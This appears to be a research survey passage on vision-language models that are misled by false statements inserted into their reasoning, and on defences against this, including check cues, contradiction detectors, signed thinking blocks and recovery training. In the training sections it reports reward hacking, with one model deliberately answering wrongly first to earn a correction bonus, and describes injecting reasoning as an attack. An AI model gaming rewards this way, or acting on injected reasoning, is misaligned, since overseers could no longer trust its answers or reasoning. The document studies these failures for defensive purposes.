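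Models also contradict themselves about images when nobody has inserted text into their reasoning. In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) showed models pairs of nearly identical pictures and asked whether they were the same and, separately, whether they were different. GPT-4o gave contradictory answers for 5 percent of easy pairs and 23 percent of hard ones. Sometimes a model attended to the region that had changed but described the change wrongly. Researchers who count contradictions after an insertion need the rate without one for comparison.

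### When following an error counts as faithful

The mistake test that Lanham and colleagues used in 2023 and the benchmark of Lyu and colleagues both put an error into the model's reasoning and let the model continue, but they score a changed answer in opposite ways. In the mistake test, it is a good sign because it shows that the model depends on its written reasoning, while in the benchmark it is a failure to check the image.

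The conflict is exact on capable items, where a model's answer changes whenever it does not recover:

share of answers that change = 1 − recovery

On photographs, the false statement changed 84 percent of ERNIE-4.5-VL's answers and 16 percent of Gemma-4-26B's. If faithfulness meant only that a model's answers depend on the text, ERNIE would be the most faithful of the ten models and Gemma the least.

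Zhao and colleagues describe a similar contrast among their models. Some behave like "stubborn experts" that keep their original answer whatever the reasoning contains, while others follow the reasoning to a wrong conclusion. A stubborn expert is more useful to someone who only needs the answer. But its reasoning is of little use for supervision, because the text can describe a red cap while something else produces the answer "black".

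This does not mean that a model has to give up one quality to gain the other. In an open thinking block, the model can add to the text before it answers. Suppose someone inserts "The cap is red" and the photograph shows a black cap:

| What the model writes next | Final answer | Resists the error | Answer matches the reasoning's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues from "red" | Red | No | Yes |
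| Continues from "red" | Black | Yes | No |
| Describes a black cap without comment | Black | Yes | Yes |
| Writes that the earlier sentence is wrong and the cap is black | Black | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows meet both standards, and in the fourth the model also tells the reader what happened. But the mistake test would count them against the model because the final answer did not change. A fairer test would check whether the answer depends on all of the reasoning, including any correction. One way to do this is to delete the correction and let the model continue. When Fan and colleagues did so, the models usually returned to their old answer, so those corrections had affected the final answer.

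Balasubramanian and colleagues raise a more basic objection to judging faithfulness by altering the reasoning. The model would not normally write the altered text, so its response may not show how it uses its own reasoning. The reasoning and the answer may also both depend on a third factor, such as an early reading of the image. They instead check whether the reasoning discloses a known cue, which avoids these problems but cannot show whether the reasoning contributed to the answer.

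The proprietary models in Zhao and colleagues' comparison were both more robust and more consistent than the open ones, which is the best evidence that the two qualities can occur together. Training that rewards only consistency does not guarantee robustness, because a model that accepts the false sentence and answers "red" is also fully consistent.

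## Defences that leave the model's weights unchanged

Developers can try to keep false statements out of a model's reasoning, or help the model recover from them, without retraining it. These measures can also make the model get questions wrong that it would otherwise answer correctly, because most of what a model writes in its reasoning is probably true, and a model that distrusts all of it loses useful information. A defence therefore needs testing on true statements as well as false ones.

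### Restricting who can write the reasoning

The simplest defence is to stop customers from writing text into the model's turn, which is called prefilling. In 2025, Anthropic allowed prefilling only when Claude answered without reasoning first. *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a changelog from the software company Agno, reports that Claude 4.6 and later models do not support it at all.

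Conversations with several turns give attackers another opportunity to inject reasoning, because the customer's software sends the earlier turns back with each request. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Thinking*, each thinking block comes with a signature, which is an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The customer returns the signature unchanged, and Anthropic's server decrypts it to reconstruct what Claude wrote. Customers can read at most a summary of the reasoning. On the newest models, the summary is hidden by default, leaving its field empty, and the server ignores any text a customer adds there. *Thinking encryption*, from AWS, the Amazon cloud service that also offers Claude, adds that the signature is used to verify that Claude generated the block.

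Another rule protects the text before a thinking block. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API returns an error if the system prompt, tools or messages differ from those that produced the reasoning. The rule covers all API accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only accounts created since 31 August 2026 on four other recent models. The rule should also stop customers from replacing a photograph while keeping the reasoning about it, as researchers did in the image-swap experiment.

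Anthropic introduced this rule to hinder distillation, the training of another model on Claude's output without permission. The checks establish where the reasoning came from, not whether it is true. If Claude misreads a photograph, the signature also preserves that mistake.

Customers can still put false claims in the prompt. They can apparently also invent an earlier visible answer that misdescribes an image, because Claude's current default mode does not require earlier turns to begin with a thinking block. None of these defences protect open-weight models.

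These restrictions also affect legitimate customers, who used prefills to enforce formats such as JSON or to keep a character consistent in role play. Software that shortens old conversations or changes tools partway through may need adjusting. Customers can instead let the API drop the affected thinking blocks, but Anthropic warns that this can make the model generate significantly more text. Customers also cannot correct an error in the hidden reasoning or add a reminder to check it. Most of the defences below need that kind of access, so only Anthropic could apply them to Claude's reasoning.

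### Appending "Wait"

A developer who does control the reasoning can try adding a single word. Von Recum and colleagues appended "Wait" immediately after each of their seven changes to a text model's reasoning and let the model continue. They used the logic problems and again measured majority robustness (at least five of eight continuations correct). The table shows the average gain in percentage points across nine models, for five of the changes at three positions in the reasoning.

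| What came before "Wait" | 10% of the way through | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of unrelated reasoning | +20.5 | +8.0 | +6.7 |
| Wikipedia paragraph | +3.2 | +1.5 | +1.4 |
| Invented fact | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.4 |
| Wrong step | +0.9 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Correct step from another model | +0.6 | 0.0 | +0.1 |

"Wait" helped greatly when the model had started on the wrong topic, but it added only about one point after a wrong fact or step, partly because most of these models already recovered from a single wrong step nearly every time, leaving little room for improvement. EXAONE-Deep-32B, which unrelated reasoning had disrupted badly, gained 10.9 points on average across the seven changes at the earliest position, while QwQ-32B gained 0.3.

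The word did no measurable harm after a correct step. However, majority robustness can hide small losses, because a problem still counts as solved if three of the eight continuations go wrong.

These results provide little evidence about images, because "Wait" doesn't identify the doubtful claim or the evidence against it. A model can notice that it has drifted to another topic by rereading the question, but to catch an error such as "The cap is red", it has to check the cap in the image.

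### Telling the model to check the image

A check cue is a more specific defence. Lyu and colleagues added the sentence "Let me check this condition against the image." directly after the inserted statement, inside the open thinking block. They tested all ten models on 250 questions per domain, using each model's capable items.

The "false" columns give the change in recovery after a false statement, in percentage points. The "true" columns give the share of correct answers the model kept when the statement was true. The bottom row averages all ten models.

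| Model | Photographs, false | Charts, false | Mathematics, false | Photographs, true | Charts, true | Mathematics, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | +15.1 | +25.4 | +2.7 | 98.8% | 89.6% | 86.2% |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL | +8.6 | +29.5 | +13.5 | 90.6% | 88.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | +8.4 | +11.6 | +12.3 | 95.5% | 77.6% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | +6.2 | −0.9 | 0.0 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
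| Qwen3.6-35B | +4.6 | −14.5 | +5.4 | 99.0% | 79.6% | 97.9% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | +2.7 | −3.6 | −13.5 | 99.5% | 86.2% | 84.1% |
| MiMo-VL-7B | +2.0 | −1.4 | +9.7 | 97.5% | 95.2% | 90.3% |
| Mean of all 10 | +7.9 | +7.1 | +2.1 | 97.5% | 89.3% | 91.6% |

The cue raised recovery on photographs for every model, by 2.0 to 15.1 points, though the gains for Qwen3.6-35B, GLM-4.1V-9B and MiMo-VL-7B could be due to chance. With twice as many questions, the mean gain on photographs was slightly larger, at 9.4 points, and GLM-4.1V-9B's gain was distinguishable from chance.

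Even with the cue, the weakest models still usually answered wrongly. Kimi-VL recovered on 25 percent of photograph questions and ERNIE-4.5-VL on 24 percent, although their reasoning now contained a promise to check the image. The researchers recorded attention in four models, using statements worded as conditions of the task. The cue briefly increased attention to the image, but the increase disappeared within about 30 tokens, whether or not the model went on to correct its answer.

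On charts and mathematics, the cue made some models worse at rejecting false statements and most models worse at using true ones. In one chart example, Qwen3.6-35B was asked for the difference between two values, and the inserted statement was true. After the cue, the model verified the statement against the chart and gave "True" as its final answer instead of the difference.

The averages allow a rough estimate of when the cue is worth adding. If it gains G points after false statements and loses L points after true ones, it raises accuracy overall only when the share of false statements exceeds

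L / (G + L)

For photographs, G is 7.9 and L is 2.5, so about 25 percent of the statements would have to be false. The threshold is about 60 percent for charts and 80 percent for mathematics. These thresholds are somewhat too high, because Lyu and colleagues kept only questions that the model had answered correctly after the true statement, and a second run without the cue would also lose a few of those answers by chance.

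Models' own statements about charts and mathematics are surely wrong far less often than that, so adding the cue to every response would probably do more harm than good on those tasks. On photographs, the harm and good might be about equal. The cue makes most sense when a developer already has reason to distrust the text, for instance because it comes from a weaker model.

A request from the user might work better than a reminder in the model's own reasoning. In Shi and colleagues' image-swap experiment, a user's request restored most of the largest model's accuracy, but the model's own check did not.

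### Strengthening attention to the image

Attention steering changes the model's computation as it runs instead of its text. The simplest version, doubling the weight of the image tokens, hardly changed recovery in the earlier test of InternVL3.5-8B and MiMo-VL-7B. Lyu and colleagues also tested a more adaptive method called SAVAA. At each step t, it multiplies the scores of the image tokens in layers 4 to 14 by

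1 + 0.3 · rₜ

where rₜ is a risk value that the method updates as the model writes. The image therefore receives the largest boost at the steps that the method treats as riskiest.

SAVAA lowered InternVL3.5's recovery from 61.1 to 58.6 percent, which could be due to chance. It raised MiMo-VL's from 70.3 to 75.0 percent, the only clear gain from steering in these tests. When the false statement was worded as a condition of the task, neither SAVAA nor doubling changed recovery by more than 2 points in either model.

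A fuller version of SAVAA also reduces the scores of text tokens. Lyu and colleagues tested it on statements worded as conditions, where recovery fell by 6 points in InternVL3.5 and 12 in MiMo-VL. Out of 750 responses, the number that ran out of tokens before reaching an answer rose from 28 to 118 in InternVL3.5 and from 73 to 356 in MiMo-VL. A model needs its earlier text to keep track of what it is doing, so weakening all of that text to suppress one false sentence disrupts the rest of its reasoning.

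The milder version may also slightly reduce accuracy when no statement is inserted. Both models scored about 2 points lower with it on the capable photograph questions, though chance could explain both differences. The weak results fit the earlier finding that models that adopt a false claim usually still attend to the object the claim is about.

### Pointing out a contradiction

Another approach is to tell the model that its reasoning contradicts itself. Ma and colleagues tested this in their claim-order experiment, where answers usually followed whichever of two conflicting claims came last. After the two claims, they added a notice in the model's voice. For a sign that points left in one claim and right in the other, the notice would read, "Wait, my clues of the sign's direction do not agree. Let me check again." It names the object and the attribute but does not indicate which claim is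 correct.

The notice raised mean accuracy across four models from 20.9 to 66.6 percent when the wrong claim came last, and lowered it only slightly, from 82.8 to 81.8 percent, when the correct claim came last. If the notice had only made models switch to the other claim, accuracy would have dropped sharply in the second case.

The researchers turned this into a method called PINC, after its four steps:

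- *Pause*: the model writes its reasoning and answer, but the system holds the answer back.
- *Inspect*: a detector reads the reasoning, without the image, and looks for conflicting claims about the same attribute of the same object.
- *Notify*: if the detector finds a conflict, the system discards the answer and adds the notice to the end of the reasoning. If not, it returns the original answer.
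- *Continue*: the model reasons on from the notice and gives a new answer.

The detector consists of two copies of Qwen3-4B, a small text model, one trained to find the conflicting sentences and the other to identify the object and attribute in dispute. Ma and colleagues trained both without images. They used Claude Opus 5.5 to generate 1,000 imaginary scenes, write true and false claims about each, and turn the claims into pairs of reasoning texts, one consistent and one containing contradictions. They also shuffled sentences and reworded claims so that the detector could not rely on position or phrasing. Without these two precautions, its accuracy fell from 94.0 to 82.7 percent.

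On real reasoning, the detector found 92.5 percent of the texts with conflicts and raised false alarms on 7.3 percent of those without. False alarms were most common on texts in which the model had openly corrected itself, at about 19 percent, though the test included only 43 such texts.

The next table compares PINC with two simpler methods. The generic notice adds "Wait, let me check whether my clues conflict." to the end of every response. The majority vote takes the most common of three separate answers. The figures are percentage-point changes in accuracy, averaged over four models and four benchmarks. "Conflicting samples" are questions on which the model had contradicted itself in an earlier run.

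| Method | Conflicting samples | Other samples | All samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic notice | +3.1 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| Majority vote | +2.5 | +0.9 | +1.6 |
| PINC | +8.4 | +1.2 | +4.1 |

PINC also improved accuracy on the other samples because the models wrote new reasoning for this test, and that reasoning sometimes contained a conflict where the earlier reasoning had none.

PINC outperformed the generic notice partly because it intervenes selectively. The generic notice corrected 3.2 percent of all answers but made 2.9 percent wrong, a net gain of 0.3 points. PINC corrected 5.4 percent and made 1.3 percent wrong, a net gain of 4.1 points. Adding the generic notice only where the detector had found a conflict raised accuracy by 1.7 points, and replacing it with the specific notice added another 2.4.

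Most of the benefit comes from telling the model that there is a contradiction. Naming only the object and attribute to look at raised accuracy on conflicting samples by about 1 point, while stating only that the claims disagreed raised it by 5 to 6 points. The defence adds a modest amount of computation, with 9 to 13 percent more generated text and 2 to 3 more seconds per question.

The model still has to choose between the two claims, and it may do so without using the image. In one successful example, Qwen3-VL-8B first wrote that a street lamp was taller than a traffic light and later wrote that the traffic light was higher. After the notice, it cited only its own earlier text, which said that the traffic light stood closer to the camera. It concluded that this had made the traffic light look taller and returned to its first claim. Similar reasoning failed in another example, where the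 model concluded that a car must be closer than a crow because the car looked bigger.

An annotator examined 200 cases in which the answer was still wrong after the notice. In 44.5 percent of them, the model compared the claims and kept the wrong one. In another 17 percent, both claims were wrong, so choosing between them could not help. The detector was at fault in only 8 percent.

### A false claim that nothing contradicts

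PINC can catch an inserted statement only if the model later writes something incompatible with it. Suppose the inserted statement is "The cap is red" when the cap is another colour, and the model continues from there to the answer "red". PINC finds no contradiction, so the system returns the wrong answer. Ma and colleagues did not test PINC on inserted statements, but its design means it would almost certainly fail in this case.

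When an inserted false statement succeeds, it usually affects the model's reasoning as well as its final response. Lyu and colleagues had Claude label a sample of 3,000 responses, of which 740 gave the answer implied by the false statement. Claude labelled 675 of these as building on the statement in both the thinking block and the final response. It labelled only one as using the true fact in its reasoning and then giving the false answer, which is the pattern that PINC can correct.

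The detector would find more conflicts among the correct answers, because models that recover usually do so without mentioning the false statement, which leaves two incompatible claims in the text. PINC would probably flag many of these correct answers and prompt the model to reconsider them. The damage should be small, since the notice lowered the score by only 1 point when the correct claim came last, but there would be almost no gain. PINC is therefore a poor defence against a single inserted sentence, though it is useful against a model's own inconsistency.

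A detector would need a second source of evidence to catch such a sentence. A developer could have the model describe the image in a separate conversation, without the suspect reasoning, and compare the description with that reasoning. This would rely on models usually reading these pictures correctly when no reasoning has been injected. However, the description would have to mention the right detail, and about a fifth of the descriptions drafted for Lyu and colleagues' text comparison did not.

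### Looking again and summarising the correction

The most elaborate of these defences gives the model new visual input. Zhu and colleagues designed Active Visual-Context Refinement for the video questions on which models rarely refuted an inserted error. The method has three parts:

- *Check*: when the model is uncertain, it writes a special marker and a start and end time. The system then shows it that part of the video, or the whole video if the times are not in a valid format.
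- *Fold*: when a stretch of reasoning ends in a correction, the system adds a short factual summary of the result.
- *Retry*: an evaluator looks for signs of uncertainty and for contradictions between the reasoning and the answer. If it finds any, the model starts again and has to re-examine the video.

The researchers tested the method on two models, with a wrong entity in the first or second step of the reasoning. For comparison, they had the models verify their first answer in writing, without new frames. They also tested the method with either the check or the fold removed. Each figure is the percentage of correct answers on 100 samples.

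| Model and position of the error | No defence | Written verification | Full method | Without check | Without fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keye-Preview-8B, step 1 | 36% | 38% | 47% | 37% | 44% |
| Keye-Preview-8B, step 2 | 35% | 39% | 44% | 36% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, step 1 | 28% | 27% | 36% | 28% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, step 2 | 35% | 36% | 41% | 34% | 41% |

The full method raised accuracy by 6 to 11 points, and nearly all of the gain disappeared without the check. Written verification alone had little effect, and folding added 0 to 4 points, which could easily be chance with so few samples.

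With the method, the models also recovered more often by openly refuting the error, which they did in 19 to 31 percent of responses, compared with 0 to 3 percent without a defence. But the language model that judged the responses still classed 51 to 70 percent as contaminated by the error.

The paper describes folding in two incompatible ways. According to the introduction, folding removes the wrong text, but according to the method section, the old text stays in place and the summary follows it. Removal could be much more effective, since deleting the evidence for an outdated answer sharply raised accuracy in Fan and colleagues' experiment. A summary placed after the error would have to outweigh it, as any later claim would. To delete the error, however, the system must first identify which sentences are wrong.

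All of these tests began with altered reasoning, so they do not show how often the method would make a model abandon a correct step. That drawback made check cues unattractive on charts and mathematics.

*ReGround* (2026) reports that revisiting an image without guidance can make models second-guess themselves and become less accurate, while first diagnosing what needs checking directs them to the relevant evidence. Unlike the other methods here, ReGround changes the weights, because it trains models to recognise when to look again and what to re-examine. It improved two models across eight benchmarks with a moderate amount of extra computation. An inserted sentence is hard to catch even with targeted diagnosis, because the model has to single out one plausible claim that nothing else in its reasoning gives it cause to doubt.

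## Training models to check their reasoning against the image

Further training could teach a model to check its reasoning without a reminder, but only if the training includes false statements for the model to reject, and ordinary training includes very few.

### Why ordinary training gives little practice

Developers often start with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce written examples. Training lowers the loss

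loss = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | v, q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

so the model learns to predict each token from the image, the question and the earlier text of the same example. Lyu and colleagues point out that these examples are mostly consistent from beginning to end. If one of them contains "The cap is black", the photograph shows a black cap and the rest of the reasoning agrees. A model can then predict the answer equally well from the sentence or from the photograph, so the loss gives it no reason to compare the two.

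Reinforcement learning usually follows, and in this stage the model does train on responses that contain its own mistakes. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes a group of responses to each question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. This can strengthen a correction only if at least one of the responses contains it.

Such corrections are very rare. In *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026) appended "Wait" to responses from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which had answered 79.8 percent of the questions correctly. This changed 0.3 percent of all answers from wrong to right and 0.2 percent from right to wrong, so the model corrected only about 1.5 percent of its errors. Prompting a model to correct itself during reinforcement learning raised the share of successful corrections only slightly, to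 less than 1 percent of responses.

The same gap appears when researchers insert errors. In *Sherlock*, Ding and Zhang (2025) had a text model rewrite one influential step in the first half of a response to make it wrong. They tested LLaVA-CoT, trained on written examples, and VL-Rethinker, trained with reinforcement learning meant to encourage self-reflection. Accuracy often fell to about 25 percent, roughly the level of guessing. On the 1,000 questions of MathVista, a visual mathematics benchmark, words such as "wait" or "check" followed the error in only 104 of LLaVA-CoT's responses and 94 of VL-Rethinker's. Of those responses, 28 percent of LLaVA-CoT's and 64 percent of VL-Rethinker's reached the correct answer.

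### Fine-tuning on recoveries

The most direct remedy is to show a model examples of the missing behaviour. Lyu and colleagues did this with InternVL3.5-8B and MiMo-VL-7B, using 750 questions from their benchmark for training and another 750 for testing. They trained two versions of each model on the same questions:

- The *recovery* version learned from reasoning that begins with a false statement, checks it against the image and reaches the correct answer.
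- The *control* version learned from reasoning that begins with a true statement and reaches the same answer.

The control shows how much of any improvement comes just from practice on this kind of question. In both versions, the researchers excluded the inserted statement from the loss, because otherwise the recovery version would also have learned to write false statements. They trained for three passes through the data using LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

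The table shows recovery on the test questions that the original model could answer. The last column gives the result for statements that begin with "Looking at the image", a wording absent from the training data.

| Model and version | Photographs | Charts | Mathematics | All | All, new wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B, original | 48.2% | 59.5% | 73.9% | 61.1% | 43.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B, control | 57.8% | 71.1% | 78.7% | 69.6% | 63.9% |
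| InternVL3.5-8B, recovery | 80.7% | 90.2% | 93.6% | 88.4% | 87.3% |
| MiMo-VL-7B, original | 47.5% | 91.3% | 71.3% | 70.3% | 54.8% |
| MiMo-VL-7B, control | 49.0% | 64.3% | 63.1% | 58.8% | 57.2% |
| MiMo-VL-7B, recovery | 73.2% | 94.2% | 87.7% | 85.2% | 82.8% |

Recovery training also reduced adoption of the false answer, from 27.3 to 4.7 percent in InternVL3.5 and from 21.5 to 2.5 percent in MiMo-VL. The new wording had lowered recovery by 16 to 17 points in the original models but lowered it by only 1 to 2 points in the trained ones, so they had evidently learned more than a response to one sentence pattern.

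The comparison with the controls overstates the benefit somewhat, because the control versions often ran out of tokens before they answered. This happened in 135 of 750 responses for the InternVL3.5 control and 230 for the MiMo-VL control, compared with 42 and 96 for the recovery versions. The recovery versions were 20 and 25 points more accurate than the controls over all 750 questions, but 11 and 14 points more accurate when only finished responses are counted.

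The comparison is cleanest on photographs, where the recovery and control versions ran out of tokens about equally often. The recovery versions still led by 23 and 24 points on the photograph questions that the original models could answer. The original models also needed the most help with photographs.

These tests cover a narrow range of errors. Each one used a single false sentence at the start of the reasoning, and all the questions came from the same three collections as the training data. Lyu and colleagues did not test a longer false argument, which could support its claim with reasons and invented details. They also did not test an adaptive attacker, who would try many wordings on the trained model and keep the ones that work. They report no post-training results for errors in later steps or for claims worded as conditions of the task. The condition wording would have been a useful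 further test because it had reduced recovery to about 47 percent in both models before training.

### Reinforcement learning with misleading examples

Zhao and colleagues used rewards instead of demonstrations. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 32,000 spatial questions and 15,000 counting questions, sampling eight responses per question. A response earned 1 if it had the required format and the correct answer, 0.1 if only the format was right, and 0 otherwise. The content of the reasoning did not affect the reward.

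A second run added 2,100 geometry problems. A third run used the same data but gave the model hints on some of the spatial and counting questions. Each of these questions had a 10 percent chance of getting each of four hints: a true caption, a false caption, a true opening for the reasoning or a false opening. The other 60 percent stayed unchanged. The researchers included true hints because a model that saw only false ones could learn to reject every hint without looking at the image.

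Accuracy rose during training, even on questions with false reasoning. Adding geometry problems helped on most of the benchmarks, even though the benchmarks test counting and spatial relations. After training with hints, the model was almost as accurate with a false caption as it normally was. The training helped less against false reasoning, although the model had seen both kinds of error equally often. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models strongly tend to continue any reasoning already present but can treat a caption as optional background.

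The model trained with hints often responded to a false caption by describing the scene again. In one example, the false caption was that some books were closer to the shelves than a lamp was. The model described the layout again and correctly chose the lamp. In other responses, the new description only paraphrased the false caption.

As accuracy rose, reasoning-answer consistency often fell, even on questions without hints. Zhao and colleagues measured consistency as the share of responses in which the reasoning was correct and matched the answer, as judged by a language model. After false captions, consistency stayed higher with training with hints than in the other runs, but the gap between accuracy and consistency still grew. This can happen because a correct answer receives a reward of 1 whether or not the reasoning supports it.

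The researchers present these results as curves over training, and repeated runs with different random seeds sometimes differed more than runs with different data. The general trends are therefore better supported than any exact ranking of the three training sets.

### When rewarding consistency backfires

Zhao and colleagues tried to stop the drift by changing the reward so that a correct answer earned credit only if a judge model rated the reasoning as supporting it. Without hints in the training data, this kept accuracy and consistency from diverging. When they combined the new reward with hints, training became unstable and often collapsed.

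The resulting model tended to copy whatever hint it received. In one example, a photograph shows carrot sticks, but the caption calls them celery sticks. The model trained on both hints and consistency repeated the caption as its entire reasoning and answered "celery sticks". The model trained with hints alone described orange, cylindrical items and answered "carrot sticks".

Zhao and colleagues suspect that true hints make the new reward too easy to earn. A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that a model ignores all hints and answers correctly from the image with probability p. After a false hint, only a share c of its correct answers come with reasoning that the judge accepts, because the false text is still there. If half the hints are true, the average reward on questions with hints is

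p(1 + c) / 2

Copying every hint earns an average reward of ½, since the copied answer is right half the time and always matches the reasoning. Copying therefore earns more reward than using the image whenever p(1 + c) is less than 1. With invented values of p = 0.7 and c = 0.3, using the image earns 0.455 and copying earns 0.5. Under the original reward, which ignores consistency, using the image would earn 0.7 and copying would still earn 0.5.

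The calculation leaves out the small format reward and the questions without hints, but it suggests the reward fails mainly when a model cannot yet write a clean correction. Training on demonstrations like those of Lyu and colleagues could teach that skill first, and the consistency reward would then favour copying less. None of these studies tested the combination. Lyu and colleagues also report no measure of consistency for their fine-tuned models, so it is unclear whether those models avoid the drift.

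### Teaching models to revise their answers

Other researchers train self-correction more generally. Sherlock is a version of Llama3.2-Vision-11B that Ding and Zhang trained in three stages, using only 20,000 annotated examples. In the first stage, the loss has two parts:

loss = −[log P(Y⁺ | x) + log P(Y⁺ | x, Y⁻, t)]

Here x is the image and question, Y⁺ a good response, Y⁻ a worse one and t an instruction to revise. The first part teaches the model to answer well, and the second teaches it to replace a poor answer with a better one. In the second stage of training, the model learns to prefer good revisions to bad ones and to rewrite a response only from the point where it goes wrong. Adding noise to the image produces worse responses of varying quality. In the final stage, the model generates its own pairs of better and worse responses and learns from them without labels.

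Sherlock averaged 64.1 percent on eight ordinary benchmarks when it answered directly and 65.4 percent after revising its answers. Three comparable models averaged 63.2 to 63.9 percent and used at least five times as much annotated data. Ding and Zhang ran their inserted-error test on LLaVA-CoT and VL-Rethinker, so Sherlock's scores do not measure resistance to inserted statements. They designed Sherlock to revise a finished response when instructed, because this is easier to trigger than a correction in the middle of reasoning. An inserted statement requires a correction in the middle of reasoning, because the model isn't told that anything is wrong.

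Ding and colleagues' method, Octopus, makes corrections more common during reinforcement learning. Each response contains a first attempt, a marker and a second attempt. Octopus can pair any first attempt with any second attempt, so eight responses yield 64 possible pairs. If any first attempt is wrong and any second attempt is right, at least one pair shows a successful correction, even if the model never produced one. The model trains on a selection of these pairs with equal numbers of good and bad outcomes.

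An earlier reward scheme gave 1 for correcting a wrong first attempt but only 0.75 for getting both attempts right. After about 200 training steps, the model began to give wrong first answers despite correct reasoning and then correct them, which earned the higher reward. Octopus prevents this by initially excluding the first attempt from the loss and penalising changes in how the model writes it. Later, it also trains on the first attempt wherever the two goals do not conflict.

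On average across seven ordinary benchmarks, the resulting 8-billion-parameter model scored 9.5 points higher than its starting model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, but only 1.0 point higher than the strongest reinforcement-learning baseline. Each training step took 28 percent less time than the baseline's. The benchmarks contain no inserted false statements. The recombined pairs may also teach only a limited form of correction, because the second attempt in a pair often comes from a different response and solves the problem again without referring to the error before it. A model trained this way might recover from "The cap is red" by describing the cap again, but would have little practice at identifying the false sentence.

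*Visually Grounded Self-Reflection for Vision-Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Yin and Durrett, 2026) connects this kind of training more closely to the image. Lyu and colleagues cite it, along with Sherlock and Octopus, as evidence that models need dedicated training to revise faulty reasoning.

### Rewards for relevant visual evidence

A reward can also target the visual evidence itself. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studies models that zoom in on parts of an image and add the enlarged crops to their reasoning. Existing rewards encouraged these models to produce crops whether or not the crops showed anything useful.

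Their reward adds a term for this to the usual ones for accuracy and format:

reward = accuracy + format + α · s · m

The value of s is 1 if a separate model can answer the question from the crops alone, and 0 otherwise. The value of m is the average number of image tokens in the group's crops divided by the number in this response, so smaller crops get a larger reward. The weight α lies between 0 and 1. Because the formula multiplies s by m, a small crop gets no reward unless it contains the answer. Without m, the model learned to select very large regions, sometimes the entire image.

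On V* Bench, which asks about small details in large photographs, 76 percent of cases had crops with enough information to answer the question, compared with 41 percent for the main baseline, Pixel-Reasoner. Liu and colleagues also tested the models with corrupted reasoning. They used GPT-4o to insert mistakes into the text without changing the crops, and in a separate test they kept the original text but used crops of the wrong part of the image. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

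| Model | V* Bench: false text | V* Bench: wrong crops | HR-Bench 4K: false text | HR-Bench 4K: wrong crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −13.1 | −1.1 | −13.3 | −0.8 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | −8.2 | −1.6 | −4.5 | −0.1 |
| Trained with the new reward | −17.8 | −3.7 | −17.8 | −0.6 |

The new reward made the crops more useful, but the trained model lost at least twice as much accuracy to false text as Pixel-Reasoner did. Wrong crops mattered somewhat more on V* Bench, but still far less than false text. The reward may not be the only cause of the difference between the models, because their training data also differed and each was tested only on questions where it had used crops. Still, there is no sign here that learning to select good visual evidence teaches a model to reject text that contradicts it, and the reward never required the model to resolve such conflicts.

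### Rejecting false notes without discarding true ones

Training against false statements could make a model disregard its reasoning altogether. Lyu and colleagues' recovery data carried this risk because every inserted statement was false. Their results on all 250 photograph test questions, including those the original models could not answer, show how far the trained models came to disregard their reasoning.

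| Model and version | Nothing inserted | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B, original | 68.0% | 94.8% | 35.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B, recovery | 77.6% | 93.6% | 66.8% |
| MiMo-VL-7B, original | 79.6% | 95.2% | 39.2% |
| MiMo-VL-7B, recovery | 82.4% | 91.2% | 66.4% |

After training, the models still used true statements, which raised accuracy by 16 points in InternVL3.5 and 9 in MiMo-VL, compared with 27 and 16 before training. A model that had learned to treat every opening sentence as false would have lost accuracy.

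This extra caution reduces accuracy after true statements by much less than training improves it after false ones. For InternVL3.5, training raised accuracy by 31.6 points after false statements and lowered it by 1.2 after true ones. By the same break-even calculation as for check cues, training improves overall accuracy if more than about 4 percent of the statements are false. For MiMo-VL, which gained 27.2 points and lost 4.0, the threshold is about 13 percent. Both thresholds apply only to photograph questions with an inserted statement. On questions with no inserted statement, training raised accuracy in both models.

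How much a model should trust a note also depends on how often notes are right. Suppose a model reads a cap's colour correctly 95 percent of the time. If notes are right half the time, as the hints were in Zhao and colleagues' training data, the model's reading is 19 times as likely to be right as the note when the two disagree. If notes are right 99 percent of the time, the note is about 5 times as likely to be right. Training data with many false notes could therefore teach a model to distrust notes too much for ordinary use, unless it also learns to judge when its reading of the image is reliable.

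*Visual Evidence Under Cross-Examination* (2026) proposes a way to test this balance, though for visual observations rather than false sentences in reasoning. Its benchmark checks that valid evidence helps and that the same evidence loses its effect when it no longer applies. A system that ignores all evidence would pass the second check, so a third check changes the question to one the evidence does support. In one example, a boy holds a blue umbrella and a woman holds a red one. The observation "red" should not affect the answer about the boy's umbrella, but it should support "red" when the question changes to the woman's.

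The researchers also built a system called RIVET that tracks which object each observation describes. When the question changed in this way, the newly supported answer gained on average 65 percent as much probability as the original answer had gained from valid evidence. The figure was 51 percent for a similar system without this tracking.

A comparable test for inserted notes would pair "The cap is red" with photographs of red and black caps, some sharp and others badly blurred. The test needs blurred photographs because, when the photograph is sharp, a model can ignore the note and still answer correctly, so accuracy cannot show whether it has stopped using true notes. When the photograph is blurred, a true note adds information the model cannot easily get from the image, so a model that has learned to discard its notes would do worse.
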